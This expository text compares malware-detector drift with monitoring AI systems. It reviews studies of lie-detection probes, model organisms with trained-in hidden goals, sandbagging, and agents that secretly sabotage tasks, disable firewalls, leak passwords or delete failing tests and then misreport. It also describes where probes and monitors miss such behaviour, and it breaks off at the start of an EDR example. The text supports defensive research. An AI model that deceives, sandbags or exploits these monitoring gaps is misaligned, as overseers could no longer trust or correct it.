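Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much difference this makes. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They reported performance as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

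F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines recall and precision into one score. A perfect detector scores 1, and one with 80% recall and 64% precision scores 0.71. When the researchers split the apps randomly into training and test sets, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. The scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32 when they trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the following two years.

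They proposed three rules for a fair test. Every training example must be older than every test example. The malicious and harmless examples must come from the same period, because otherwise a classifier can learn to distinguish old apps from new ones. For instance, it might treat an app as harmless because the app uses an Android function that did not exist when the malware was written. Finally, the proportion of malware in the test set must be realistic.

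The third rule can matter as much as the first. When the researchers trained MaMaDroid on data that was 90% malware and tested it on later apps, its F1 was 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were. Recall was the same in both tests, but precision was lower in the second because MaMaDroid had far more harmless apps to flag by mistake.

Fair testing also changed which classifier looked best. MaMaDroid had the highest score in the original publications, up to 0.99, but came last in the time-ordered test. A deep-learning classifier did best over the full two years, with an average F1 of 0.64, although DREBIN was ahead for the first few months. The best choice might therefore depend on how often a developer plans to replace the detector.

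The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time. Besides retraining, another response is to withhold a verdict when a file looks unfamiliar. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) lists Transcend and its successor Transcendent among systems that withhold low-confidence predictions. Someone then has to examine those files by other means.

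### Newer files, new families and evasive malware

Recent results on Windows malware show a much slower decline. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 3.2 million files, mostly Windows programs, first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. VirusTotal is an online service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. The researchers trained a classifier on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12. It detected 94.48% of the malware with a 1% false-positive rate.

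*AsmRAG* (2026) tested detectors over a longer span, dividing files from June 2023 to December 2024 into four periods. The F1 score of an earlier EMBER classifier fell from 0.948 in the first period to 0.905 in the last. AsmRAG, which uses a language model to look for known malware with similar code, fell only from 0.968 to 0.951. The paper attributes this smaller drop to new variants keeping the same malicious logic when their surface features change. This is the same idea as searching for an invariant, though the evidence here that the logic stays constant is statistical.

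These declines are much smaller than those in *TESSERACT*, but the studies used different platforms, classifiers and proportions of malware, so the difference isn't evidence that newer methods have solved the problem. Drift is hard to measure even within one dataset. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) compared the rules that classifiers learned from successive periods of EMBER2024. The rules changed as malware families evolved, but the amount of drift depended heavily on the length of the periods.

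Most newer malware is similar to older malware. Joyce and colleagues therefore tested their classifier separately on two harder groups. One contained 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from the training data. The other was a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first.

For these groups, they reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the detector catches more malware. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the proportion of malware in the test.

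| Malware in the test | Share of test files that were malicious | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| All malware from the last 12 weeks | 50% | 0.9971 |
| New families | 0.9% | 0.8992 |
| Initially undetected files | 2.0% | 0.5722 |

Part of the drop between the first two rows comes from the lower share of malware in the second. But this can't explain why the classifier did worse on the initially undetected files than on the new families, because malware made up a larger share of the test with the undetected files. The age of the undetected files can't explain it either, since they came from all 64 weeks, including the year that the training data covered. Malware that had evaded existing products was also hard for a new classifier to detect, even when it was no newer than the training data.

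The challenge result also shows that a weak detector can have a high AUROC. The classifier's AUROC on those files was 0.9542, but there were about 48 harmless files for every malicious one, so ranking even a small proportion of the harmless files too high was enough to make its precision poor.

The three rows correspond only loosely to new variants, new types and adapted behaviour. A new malware family may use familiar techniques, and some of the challenge files may have escaped detection by luck.

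### When the labels and dates are wrong

All these tests depend on knowing which files are malicious, but antivirus products often disagree. VirusTotal reports each product's verdict but doesn't issue one of its own, so researchers have to decide how many detections are enough to label a file malicious. *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal and found that they combined the verdicts in various ways.

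Pendlebury and colleagues treated an app as malicious if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They excluded the apps in between, which made up about 13% of the collection they drew from. Joyce and colleagues required five detections and did not count products with known links, such as a shared detection engine, as independent votes. They also discarded files that met neither standard. Excluding ambiguous samples makes the labels more reliable but probably also makes the test easier, because files that antivirus products disagree on are likely to be hard for a classifier.

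The verdicts also change as companies update their products. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines*, collected daily verdicts on more than 14,000 files for a year so that researchers could study when the labels settle. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier work that found labels take about a year to settle. According to *Maat* (2020), the cut-off number of detections that gives the most accurate labels may also change when VirusTotal changes which products it includes.

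If Joyce and colleagues had labelled the 6,315 files in EMBER2024's challenge set on the day the files first appeared, all of them would have counted as harmless, and a correct detection would have counted as a false positive. They avoided this by using scans from at least 30 days later, but malware that every product still missed in those scans would remain in the harmless group.

The dates of samples are also uncertain. A Windows program contains a timestamp meant to show when it was built, but attackers can falsify it and some ordinary development tools replace it with an arbitrary value. Researchers therefore usually rely on the date when a file first reached VirusTotal. Raff and Kapoor (2026) note in *Trouble With Time* that this date shows only that the file existed by then. From their work at the security company CrowdStrike, they know of samples that existed for months or years without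 reaching VirusTotal or any similar service.

Raff and Kapoor trained models to estimate when each file in EMBER2024 first appeared. The models could identify many implausible timestamps, but none could put the files into a useful chronological order. A time-ordered test can therefore include old malware that looks new, and researchers have no reliable way to correct the dates.

### Freezing a product and waiting

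The testing organisation AV-Comparatives measured this more directly in commercial products by stopping their updates on a particular day and testing them on malware that appeared afterwards. For its *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010), it stopped updating 20 products on 10 February 2010 and collected malware from the next eight days. For its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), it stopped updating 12 products on 3 March 2015.

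| | 2010 test | 2015 test |
|---|---|---|
| New malware samples | 27,271 | 1,463 |
| Did testers run samples that the scan missed? | No | Yes |
| Range of results | 11–63% | 47–99% |
| Bitdefender | 50% | 99% |
| Kaspersky | 59% | 92% |
| ESET | 52% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 59% | 53% |

In 2010, even the best products missed more than a third of malware that was at most eight days newer than their last update. A tendency to raise more alarms did not explain the differences in detection rates. TrustPort and Panda both detected 63%, but in a separate test TrustPort flagged 9 harmless files and Panda flagged 47. K7 and Bitdefender both detected 50%, but K7 flagged 193 harmless files and Bitdefender flagged 3.

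The higher figures for 2015 do not show how much scanning improved, because products in that test got a second chance to block malware by its behaviour when it ran. The samples were also different, and the test was optional for manufacturers. Optional tests can leave out the weaker products. Eight companies, including Symantec and McAfee, declined to appear in AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test February 2011* (2011), where the published results ranged from 23% to 61%.

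The choice of malware can also make products look worse. AV-Comparatives used samples that were already widespread, and it noted in 2011 that malware that products block from the start is less likely to spread. The 2010 testers found that some companies had seen certain "new" files months or years earlier.

In 2015, AV-Comparatives disconnected the products it tested from their manufacturers' online services. Otherwise, the manufacturers could have added the samples to their lists of known malware during the test. AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* lists no later test of this kind.

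In AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), products blocked an average of 99.79% of 10,000 samples. The testers had stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested the products a month later, with the latest updates and an internet connection. The result therefore measures how well customers were protected from malware that antivirus companies had had weeks to study, not how much the products would have caught on the first day.

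### What a frozen test of an AI monitor would require

A developer could test an AI monitor in the same way, by saving a copy and running it on misbehaviour discovered later. The copy would have to include the alarm threshold, the monitor's instructions and any list of known tricks. If the monitor relies on a language model that another company updates, the developer would also need continued access to the old version of that model.

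A language model may have been trained on reports of an incident even if nobody included the incident in the monitor's instructions. The test should therefore use only incidents that became public after the training data cutoff for every part of the monitor.

Probes pose another problem because each one is built for one model's activations. If the developer replaces the agent with a new model, the old probe may not work at all. The developer could instead keep the same training examples and procedure and use them to build a probe for the new model. This would test whether the old examples are still adequate for training a probe, which is slightly different from testing whether the old probe still works.

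The harmless transcripts should come from the same agents, tasks and period as the bad ones. If all the bad transcripts came from a new agent and all the harmless ones from an older agent, a monitor could score well by recognising the new agent's writing style. The test also needs far more harmless transcripts than bad ones, because misbehaviour is rare in ordinary use.

Finding the bad cases is probably the hardest part. If the developer learns of misbehaviour only when its own monitor raises an alarm, the test will contain no cases that the monitor missed, and measured recall will be 100%. Cases could also come from user reports, investigations of damage, and people reading randomly chosen transcripts. The developer should record both when each event happened and when someone discovered it, since an old kind of cheating can go unnoticed for months.

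Several people should label the transcripts independently, and the developer should report the disputed ones separately rather than discard them. Having several AI monitors vote on the labels would be risky if they were built on the same model, for the same reason that Joyce and colleagues did not count related antivirus products separately. Reviewing the labels again some months later would help, but it may settle them less well than it does for malware. An analyst can take a malicious file apart, while an agent's purpose may remain unclear even with a complete record of its actions.

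*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) shows that part of this is feasible. It contains ten months of dated prompts, including ordinary requests and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. One detector started with a month of human labels, then continued training on its own verdicts, and matched a detector trained with correct labels for all the data. However, this tested continual updating, and jailbreaks are easier to collect than sabotage by an agent because users send them in large numbers.

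An AI developer might have only a few dozen confirmed cases of serious misbehaviour, and several could be near-copies from the same agent doing the same task. Even if a monitor caught 18 of 20 independent cases, its recall on cases of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. AV-Comparatives gathered 27,271 malware samples in eight days, but a developer that waited for a comparable number of misbehaviour cases would probably have replaced both the agent and the monitor long before the test was ready.

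## Whether lie detectors recognise kinds of lie they were not trained on

Malware classifiers tend to lose accuracy as malware changes. Researchers have looked for a similar weakness in lie detectors for AI models by training the detectors on some kinds of lie and testing them on others. A lie here means a statement the model believes to be false. Detecting lies is useful because a model that conceals misbehaviour will often have to lie, at least when someone asks what it did.

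Lie detectors can also use evidence that antivirus software lacks. An analyst can read every instruction in a malicious program, but the program doesn't record whether anyone meant harm. A language model's activations may differ depending on whether the model believes what it is writing, and a developer running the model can read them all.

### Training a linear probe

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers for every token, 5,120 of them in one medium-sized Qwen model. Like IBM's boot-virus network, a linear probe calculates a weighted sum, here of these numbers instead of counts of byte sequences. It adds a constant and converts the total *s* into a score between 0 and 1:

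score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a model computed only two numbers per token, the weights were 2 and −1, and the constant was −1. Activations of 0.5 and 1 would give a sum of −1 and a score of 0.27. Activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would give a sum of 1.5 and a score of 0.82.

To find the weights, researchers need honest and deceptive examples that differ in little else. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe. Researchers insert a simple statement, for example about blue whales, as the model's reply to two different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive person. They record the activations at one layer but leave out the last five tokens, so that the reply stops at "The blue whale is the..." before it becomes true or false. The words of the reply are the same in both cases, and training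 adjusts the weights to predict which instruction came before them.

The researchers score a new reply by averaging over its tokens. They usually set the threshold using ordinary conversations, for example so that the probe flags 1% of them.

### Early success and a harder benchmark

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested this method at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They applied the probes to Llama 3.3 70B in situations very different from the training examples. In one, the model worked as a trader and concealed its use of insider information. In another, it deliberately did badly on a safety test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated conversations.

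These results suggested that a probe trained on simple statements had learned something general about deception. But the probe sometimes reacted to the topic of deception without any actual deception, and the researchers considered it too weak to be a robust defence. Its false-positive rate was measured on unrelated conversations, so it doesn't show how often the probe would flag an honest trader.

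Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated part of this work at UK AISI and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each reply, as the original paper described. When they corrected this, recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC.

The probes did much worse on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained with instruction pairs were near chance on most of its seven datasets at the usual 1% threshold. In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier tests showed that they know them. The benchmark's probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, which means it usually scored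 honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

Al Zami and colleagues trained the same type of probe on a layer nearer the middle of the model, and the AUROC rose to 0.936. But the probe still caught none of the 139 lies, because they all scored below the usual threshold, which was set on ordinary conversations.

### Different probes for different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues investigated whether deception is too varied for one pair of instructions to cover. Working with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, they wrote pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and 34 pairs that expressed the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different words. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses.

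| Probe | Mean AUROC on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on a small separate sample | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after the test | 0.797 |

When they instead trained a probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations differed between lies and honest answers in nearly every dataset, but apparently not in the same way each time. The difference may not always have been a sign of lying, since a probe can use any regularity that distinguishes the two groups.

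The 0.797 figure is a ceiling, because the researchers picked the winning probes after seeing the results. A developer could approach it only by knowing which kind of deception to expect. To test whether knowing this would help, they generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe beat the original one on 12 of them, but it was among the three best probes on only 8. Matching a probe to a kind of deception therefore helps somewhat, but a developer can't do it for a kind that nobody has thought of.

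The researchers also trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, factual statements, layers and tokens used. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the factual statements only 2.5%. Collecting lies about more subjects would therefore probably do little to improve a probe of this type.

Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may treat it as deceptive for a model to tell the truth when its role calls for a lie. In one false alarm, the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the model answered truthfully. The original probe flagged the answer, but a probe trained with instructions about overt lies did not. On the dataset that contains cases like this, the original probe's AUROC was 0.374,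 and the best specialised probe reached only 0.697.

### Fine-tuning a model to detect its own lies

Researchers had written the model's replies in these probes' training data. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors would transfer better if trained on lies that models produced themselves. They built 12 settings that gave models a reason to say something false and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

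In one setting, a model acting as a family's public representative denies a criminal conviction that it confirms when asked neutrally. In another, a chess program chooses a worse move after being told in its instructions that it will be shut down if its rating rises above 1,200. In other settings, the model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion or gives a false explanation for an answer it copied from a hint.

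The researchers then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models, or trained them further to adjust their behaviour, so that they would read a transcript ending in a question such as "Did you lie?" and answer with a single letter. They trained the models on half the kinds of lie and tested them on both halves.

The detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but levelled off at 0.70–0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the original model. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and training on a wider mixture of lies did not make the detectors better at recognising kinds they were not trained on.

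Surface similarity between lies predicted which detectors would transfer. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability worked well on the deliberately bad chess, which also involved claiming an inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never recognised sandbagging. Antivirus signatures are similarly limited against new variants of a virus.

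Larger models often did better with no special training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when the researchers asked it whether a transcript contained a lie. Some of these cases were easy because the instructions in the transcript explicitly told the model to lie. Still, the result means fine-tuning a small model was a poor substitute for using a more capable one.

### Some of the lies may not have been lies

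Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor transfer, and all three cast doubt on the labels.

A model may not know why it gave an answer. In the setting with the hint, a star marks a wrong option, and the model chooses it and then gives a plausible reason that doesn't mention the star. If the process that writes the explanation has no access to the process that chose the answer, the model is making up a reason without knowing that it is false, and training couldn't teach it to report something it can't detect. As support, the researchers note that models judged a transcript better when it was presented as somebody else's than when it was presented as their own. But they also suggest that this could be because a model playing a role may avoid breaking character.

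A second explanation is that some false answers are reflexes. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it because of how the user phrased the question, without trying to mislead anyone. The third is that instructions can change what a model believes. A model told to play a company spokesperson may, within that role, believe the company's account of a product recall. Comparing its answer with what it says in a neutral setting would then wrongly identify a lie.

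The labels were unstable. The researchers first labelled responses with simple rules, such as whether the answer changed under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed these labels with all the background information, it changed about 25% of them overall and 46% for one form of flattery. The researchers chose GPT-5 for the review because it agreed most often with a human annotator, but they tested this agreement on only about ten examples of each kind.

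Cooney and colleagues found similar problems in Liars' Bench. One of its datasets counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model gets the same question right in a harmless context. They used a model trained not to refuse requests to check the answers marked as correct. It disagreed with the marked answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest responses. They estimate that about a third of the underlying exam questions may have faulty answer keys.

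When a dataset may label honest mistakes as lies, a lie detector that performs poorly on it may be failing to recognise lies or correctly not flagging honest mistakes. High scores are also hard to interpret, because a detector can learn to reproduce the labelling errors.

### Lies that come from training

In most of these experiments, the prompt gave the model a reason to lie. A model might also acquire a hidden aim during training and lie to protect it, which would be more worrying. Researchers imitate this by training hidden behaviours into models, which they call model organisms.

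Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed they were lying. These models may only have learned to give certain responses to certain questions. This affects how to interpret the auditing game for sandbagging described earlier, in which deception probes had mixed results. The team that prepared the underperforming models for that game wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If so, the models were not lying, and there was no deception for the probes to detect.

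To address this, Cooney and colleagues built 13 new model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine word endings when translating a user's sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another deliberately answers English-language mathematics questions incorrectly. The organisms state their hidden behaviour in their chain of thought, and the researchers discarded responses in which they didn't.

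They also tested whether the behaviour extended beyond the training examples. On 94% of new questions, including problems disguised as interview puzzles, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming. The gender organisms acted on the assumed gender in 60% of new cases with one base model and 78% with the other.

The researchers compared four detectors. A language model judged the whole transcript, including the chain of thought. An Apollo-style probe read the activations during the model's reply. A new probe read the activations as the model answered a question about whether it had lied. The last detector used the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions. The table shows their balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that a detector leaves unflagged. Guessing gives 0.5.

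| Detector | Lies requested in the prompt | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of the whole transcript | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Apollo-style probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so it kept some ability to rank them, but it had almost no ability to detect them at the threshold set on ordinary conversations.

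The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers produced the gender behaviour with a prompt instead of training, the "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training seems to have made these lies harder for it to detect. The Apollo-style probe was at chance in both cases, which suggests that it had trouble with this kind of lie whether it came from training or a prompt.

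The judge's result overstates its ability, because the judge could read the chain of thought that the researchers had used to select the examples. More generally, to prove that a model is lying, researchers must first establish what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. A test can therefore contain only lies that some method can already reveal. Similarly, EMBER2024 could not label a file as malware if every antivirus product still missed it.

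### A much larger training set

Hollinsworth and colleagues reduced the labelling problem by building their training set, FIBS, mostly from falsehoods that can be identified from the transcript alone. They therefore don't need to question the model about its beliefs, and can use the same examples for any model. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The estimate relies on another AI model's judgement, but that model only had to look for contradictions in the transcript.

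The 163,016 transcripts fall into 28 families. About three quarters come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a follow-up question. For instance, an assistant gives an honest or a deceptive answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". The last reply is false in two of the four combinations, so the probe can't succeed by always flagging "Yes" or by flagging every conversation that contains an earlier lie. Other families come from deception games, from pressure on models to lie, and from assistants that misreport their own actions.

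The researchers trained four types of probe, all of which read six layers of the model:

- A linear probe reads one token at each layer, and the researchers average the six scores.
- A neural-network probe works in the same way but can learn more complicated patterns at each layer.
- A covariance probe combines the layers and measures how the activations vary together across the tokens.
- An axial probe is a small neural network that compares activations across both tokens and layers.

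The AUROC of 0.987 reported earlier was the best result on the 14 sabotage scenarios, which come from the SHADE-Arena benchmark. The researchers also tested the probes on BashArena, a set of system-administration tasks in which some agents secretly try to disable a firewall, leak passwords or do other damage. The probes achieved an AUROC of 0.980 there, compared with 0.976 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

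Recall varied much more. The table shows the share of steps in SHADE-Arena that three of the probes flagged after an agent had begun its hidden task, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Agent | Neural-network probe | Axial probe | Covariance probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 39.2% | 29.9% | 29.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.5% | 61.2% | 64.5% |

The covariance probe did best on Qwen but worst on Nemotron, where the simple linear probe did best, with a recall of 45.6%, so a developer can't assume that the best design for one model will work well on another.

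The researchers set each threshold using the harmless steps from the test. A developer would have to set it before seeing the agent's work, and could get more false alarms or lower recall. On the other hand, these figures don't show how many sabotage attempts the probes would miss altogether. The researchers counted every step after the hidden task began as bad, and a single alarm might be enough to stop an agent.

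Increasing the training data from 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised the average AUROC for every combination of probe and agent, and in 9 of the 12 combinations the gain was clearly larger than chance. Most of these gains were at most 0.01, but the neural-network probe gained 0.175 on Kimi K3.

Using more families of examples helped surprisingly little. With 39,000 transcripts, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. With 6,000 transcripts, using several families was often better than using one, but by less than 0.05. The size of FIBS may therefore matter more than its variety, at least for this test.

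### Hidden goals and other beliefs

In SHADE-Arena, the researchers gave each agent its hidden task in the instructions at the start of the conversation. The text monitors could not see these instructions, but the probes used activations from a model that had just processed them, which may have given the probes an advantage. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also tested lies that nothing in the transcript reveals.

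One test used political questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. In another test, a hint led models to change an exam answer they had given ten times out of ten without the hint. The axial probe's AUROC was near the maximum on the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters.

The hidden-goal tests used seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and a new one. Each denied having its own goal, which was a lie, and denied having the other organisms' goals, which was true. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms. But at a false-positive rate of 2%, its median recall was only 40%. The researchers also asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully, and measured how strongly it leaned towards admitting the lie. This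 simple method did about as well, with a median recall of 39%.

The probe failed on the organism that underperforms in mathematics, where its AUROC was 0.63 and it flagged 5% of the lies. When the researchers put an example of the bad mathematics earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They conclude that the probe was working as intended, and that the organism doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal until the behaviour comes up in the conversation. That may be right, and a more elaborate way of reading the activations also did worst on this organism. But if any missed lie can be explained by saying the model lacked the relevant belief, it is hard to tell when a probe has failed.

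The new organism raises a similar problem. The researchers trained it to steer business customers who asked about computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents them out, and to behave normally with customers on the free tier. One line in the instructions identified the type of customer. When the organism denied its goal, the probe flagged 94% of the denials made to business customers and 2% of the same denials made to free customers.

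The organism's denial to free-tier customers is arguably true, since it never recommended Bird Labs to them in 159 tests. But an auditor who questioned it only as a free customer would wrongly conclude that it had no hidden goal. Antivirus emulators had the same trouble with viruses that spread only on certain days.

### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

The hardest dataset in Liars' Bench can be used to check whether a probe responds to a belief or to wording. Nearly all of its lies are claims not to know something, while most of its honest answers are not. Al Zami and colleagues calculated that a detector could reach an AUROC of 0.916 on Llama's responses just by flagging every denial of knowledge, without using any activations.

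They built detectors by having models play deceptive and honest characters, averaging the activations for each group, and using the difference between the averages as the detector's weights. A version based on characters who deny what they know flagged 88% of the lies in this dataset, but also 95% of the honest denials.

The next comparison used only responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, the main role-play detectors had AUROCs of up to 0.721. Random weights could reach 0.733, so these scores are no evidence that the detectors recognised lying.

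Another detector did better. To build it, the researchers inserted the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and again used the difference in average activations. The detector had an AUROC of 0.793 on the identical denials. It also beat random weights on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

So activations can contain evidence of a lie that the words do not, which is the advantage a lie detector was supposed to have over antivirus software. But the signal in these tests was fairly weak. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of their detectors caught half of the lies on any of the four models. They also tested their main detector on most of the datasets from a public lie-detection competition, where it would have placed 16th of 30, behind an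 ordinary probe trained with instruction pairs.

### Why the August and October results differ

Hopkins and colleagues published their discouraging results in August 2026, and Hollinsworth and colleagues published their much better ones in October. The experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | Hopkins and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Lies in 12 settings, including flattery, role-play and false explanations | Statements that the model believes to be false |
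| Detector | A model fine-tuned to judge transcripts | A probe on the activations of an unchanged model |
| Training data | About 5,000 examples in each division of the data | Up to 152,980 transcripts |
| Labels | About 25% changed on review | An estimated 0.74% wrong |
| Size of the model | 4–27 billion parameters | 2–550 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 |
| Main test | Kinds of lie left out of training | Sabotage, followed by a direct question |

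Model size alone can't explain the gap. The covariance probe caught 74.7% of the bad steps in SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-positive rate on the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, slightly more than on the 397-billion-parameter version. General ability may matter more. On an index of AI capability, Cooney and colleagues list a score of 42 for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 10 for the Gemma 3 model of the same size. On the smallest Qwen model, with 2 billion parameters, the best probe caught only 14%.

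The type of detector probably matters too. On the seven shared organisms, Hollinsworth and colleagues found a median AUROC of 0.94 for their axial probe and 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. Simple linear probes trained on FIBS scored between those two figures or slightly below both, depending on the layer. The axial probe's more complex design therefore seems to explain between about half and all of the improvement. The comparison isn't exact, because the teams used different questions and honest examples. It also doesn't include a fine-tuned detector like the one Hopkins and colleagues used.

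Cleaner labels must account for some of the difference. Hopkins and colleagues counted flattery and false explanations as lies even though the model may not have known it was saying anything false. FIBS leaves out most such cases, which makes detection easier but means the October results don't show whether a probe could recognise those behaviours.

The biggest difference is probably the test. Hopkins and colleagues tested whether a detector could recognise an unfamiliar kind of lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a follow-up question, which was only whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested. The answer "No" is false after acts as different as leaking a password and disabling a firewall. The probe had trained on many thousands of false answers to follow-up questions, so the kind of lie was fairly similar to its training examples even though the sabotage was new.

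This resembles generic decryption, since the follow-up question turns many kinds of misbehaviour into one kind of lie. It is promising for catching new types of misbehaviour, and the detector doesn't have to recognise every kind of deception. But unlike an encrypted virus, which had to reveal its body, an agent doesn't have to represent its action as something the user didn't request. If it doesn't, there is no lie for the probe to detect.

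Neither team tested its detectors on the other's examples. Running the FIBS probes on the 12 settings from August, with the disputed labels removed, would show how much of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar lies.

### Misleading statements that are true

An agent can deceive without saying anything false. For example, it could delete a test that its code fails and then report that all the remaining tests pass. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude true but misleading statements. Hopkins and colleagues told their judge to count omissions and half-truths as lies, but their experiment mostly elicited false statements, so it provides little evidence about either.

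Natarajan and colleagues come closest to testing this kind of deception. Their 16 kinds included evasion and partial truth, and the probe for evasion had an AUROC of 0.999 on artificial examples. However, the researchers had told the model to be evasive, and several other probes also did well on those examples. An agent that leaves something out without being told to could be much harder to detect.

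A follow-up question can sometimes turn an omission into a lie. If someone asks the agent whether it deleted any tests, the agent has to admit it, lie or avoid the question. This depends on asking the right question. In BashArena, asking about "a hidden side task" rather than about anything the user had not requested raised one probe's AUROC by 0.12. The researchers knew that some of the agents had a hidden side task, but a developer monitoring a new model would have to guess what to ask about.

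## Monitoring behaviour on computers and in AI agents

Developers can use probes to look for signs of a lie inside a model. They can also monitor an agent from outside by recording what it does and using another program to evaluate the record. Antivirus makers began doing something similar in the 2000s, when new malware was appearing faster than analysts could write signatures for it.

### From files to behaviour

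In January 2009, the chief executive of the antivirus company AVG said its analysts were seeing 40,000 new malware samples a day. Customers were exposed to each new sample until the company analysed it and sent out a signature. But many samples were altered versions of older programs and still had to do the same few things to be useful to a criminal, such as stealing passwords, sending spam or receiving commands from a remote server. A product that monitored programs for these actions could stop one that no analyst had examined.

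Symantec released a product of this kind, Norton AntiBot, in 2007. It judged running programs only by their actions and used no signatures. PC Magazine's reviewer found it better than average at identifying malware, and it flagged no legitimate programs during the test. However, it couldn't detect malware that wasn't running, and Symantec sold it as an addition to ordinary antivirus software.

Later products also kept a record of what programs had done, so that people could investigate attacks. In 2013 Anton Chuvakin, an analyst at the research company Gartner, proposed a name for these products, which the industry soon shortened to endpoint detection and response (EDR).

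### How endpoint detection and response works

EDR starts with a sensor, a small program on each computer. The sensor records which programs start, what started them and with what instructions. It also records which files they create, change or delete, and which network addresses they contact. It sends these records to a central server.

The server links related events. Starting a command tool and downloading a file are each normal. But if a word processor starts a command tool, which downloads a program and runs it, the server can show these events as one chain. Hand-written rules and learned classifiers then evaluate the whole chain.

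If the chain looks suspicious enough, the server alerts an analyst, who can examine what happened before and after and search other computers for the same program or network address. If the attack is real, the analyst can stop the program and isolate the machine by cutting all its network connections except the one to the EDR server. Staff then remove whatever the attacker left behind, or wipe the machine and restore it from a backup. The product can take some of these steps automatically when waiting for a person would let the attack do more damage.

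When researchers describe a new attack, a company can also search its stored events from the past few weeks for the same behaviour, even if nothing raised an alarm at the time.

### A file-encrypting program and a backup tool

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the criminal can demand payment for the key. In an invented example, the sensor on an office computer records these events:

| Time | Event |
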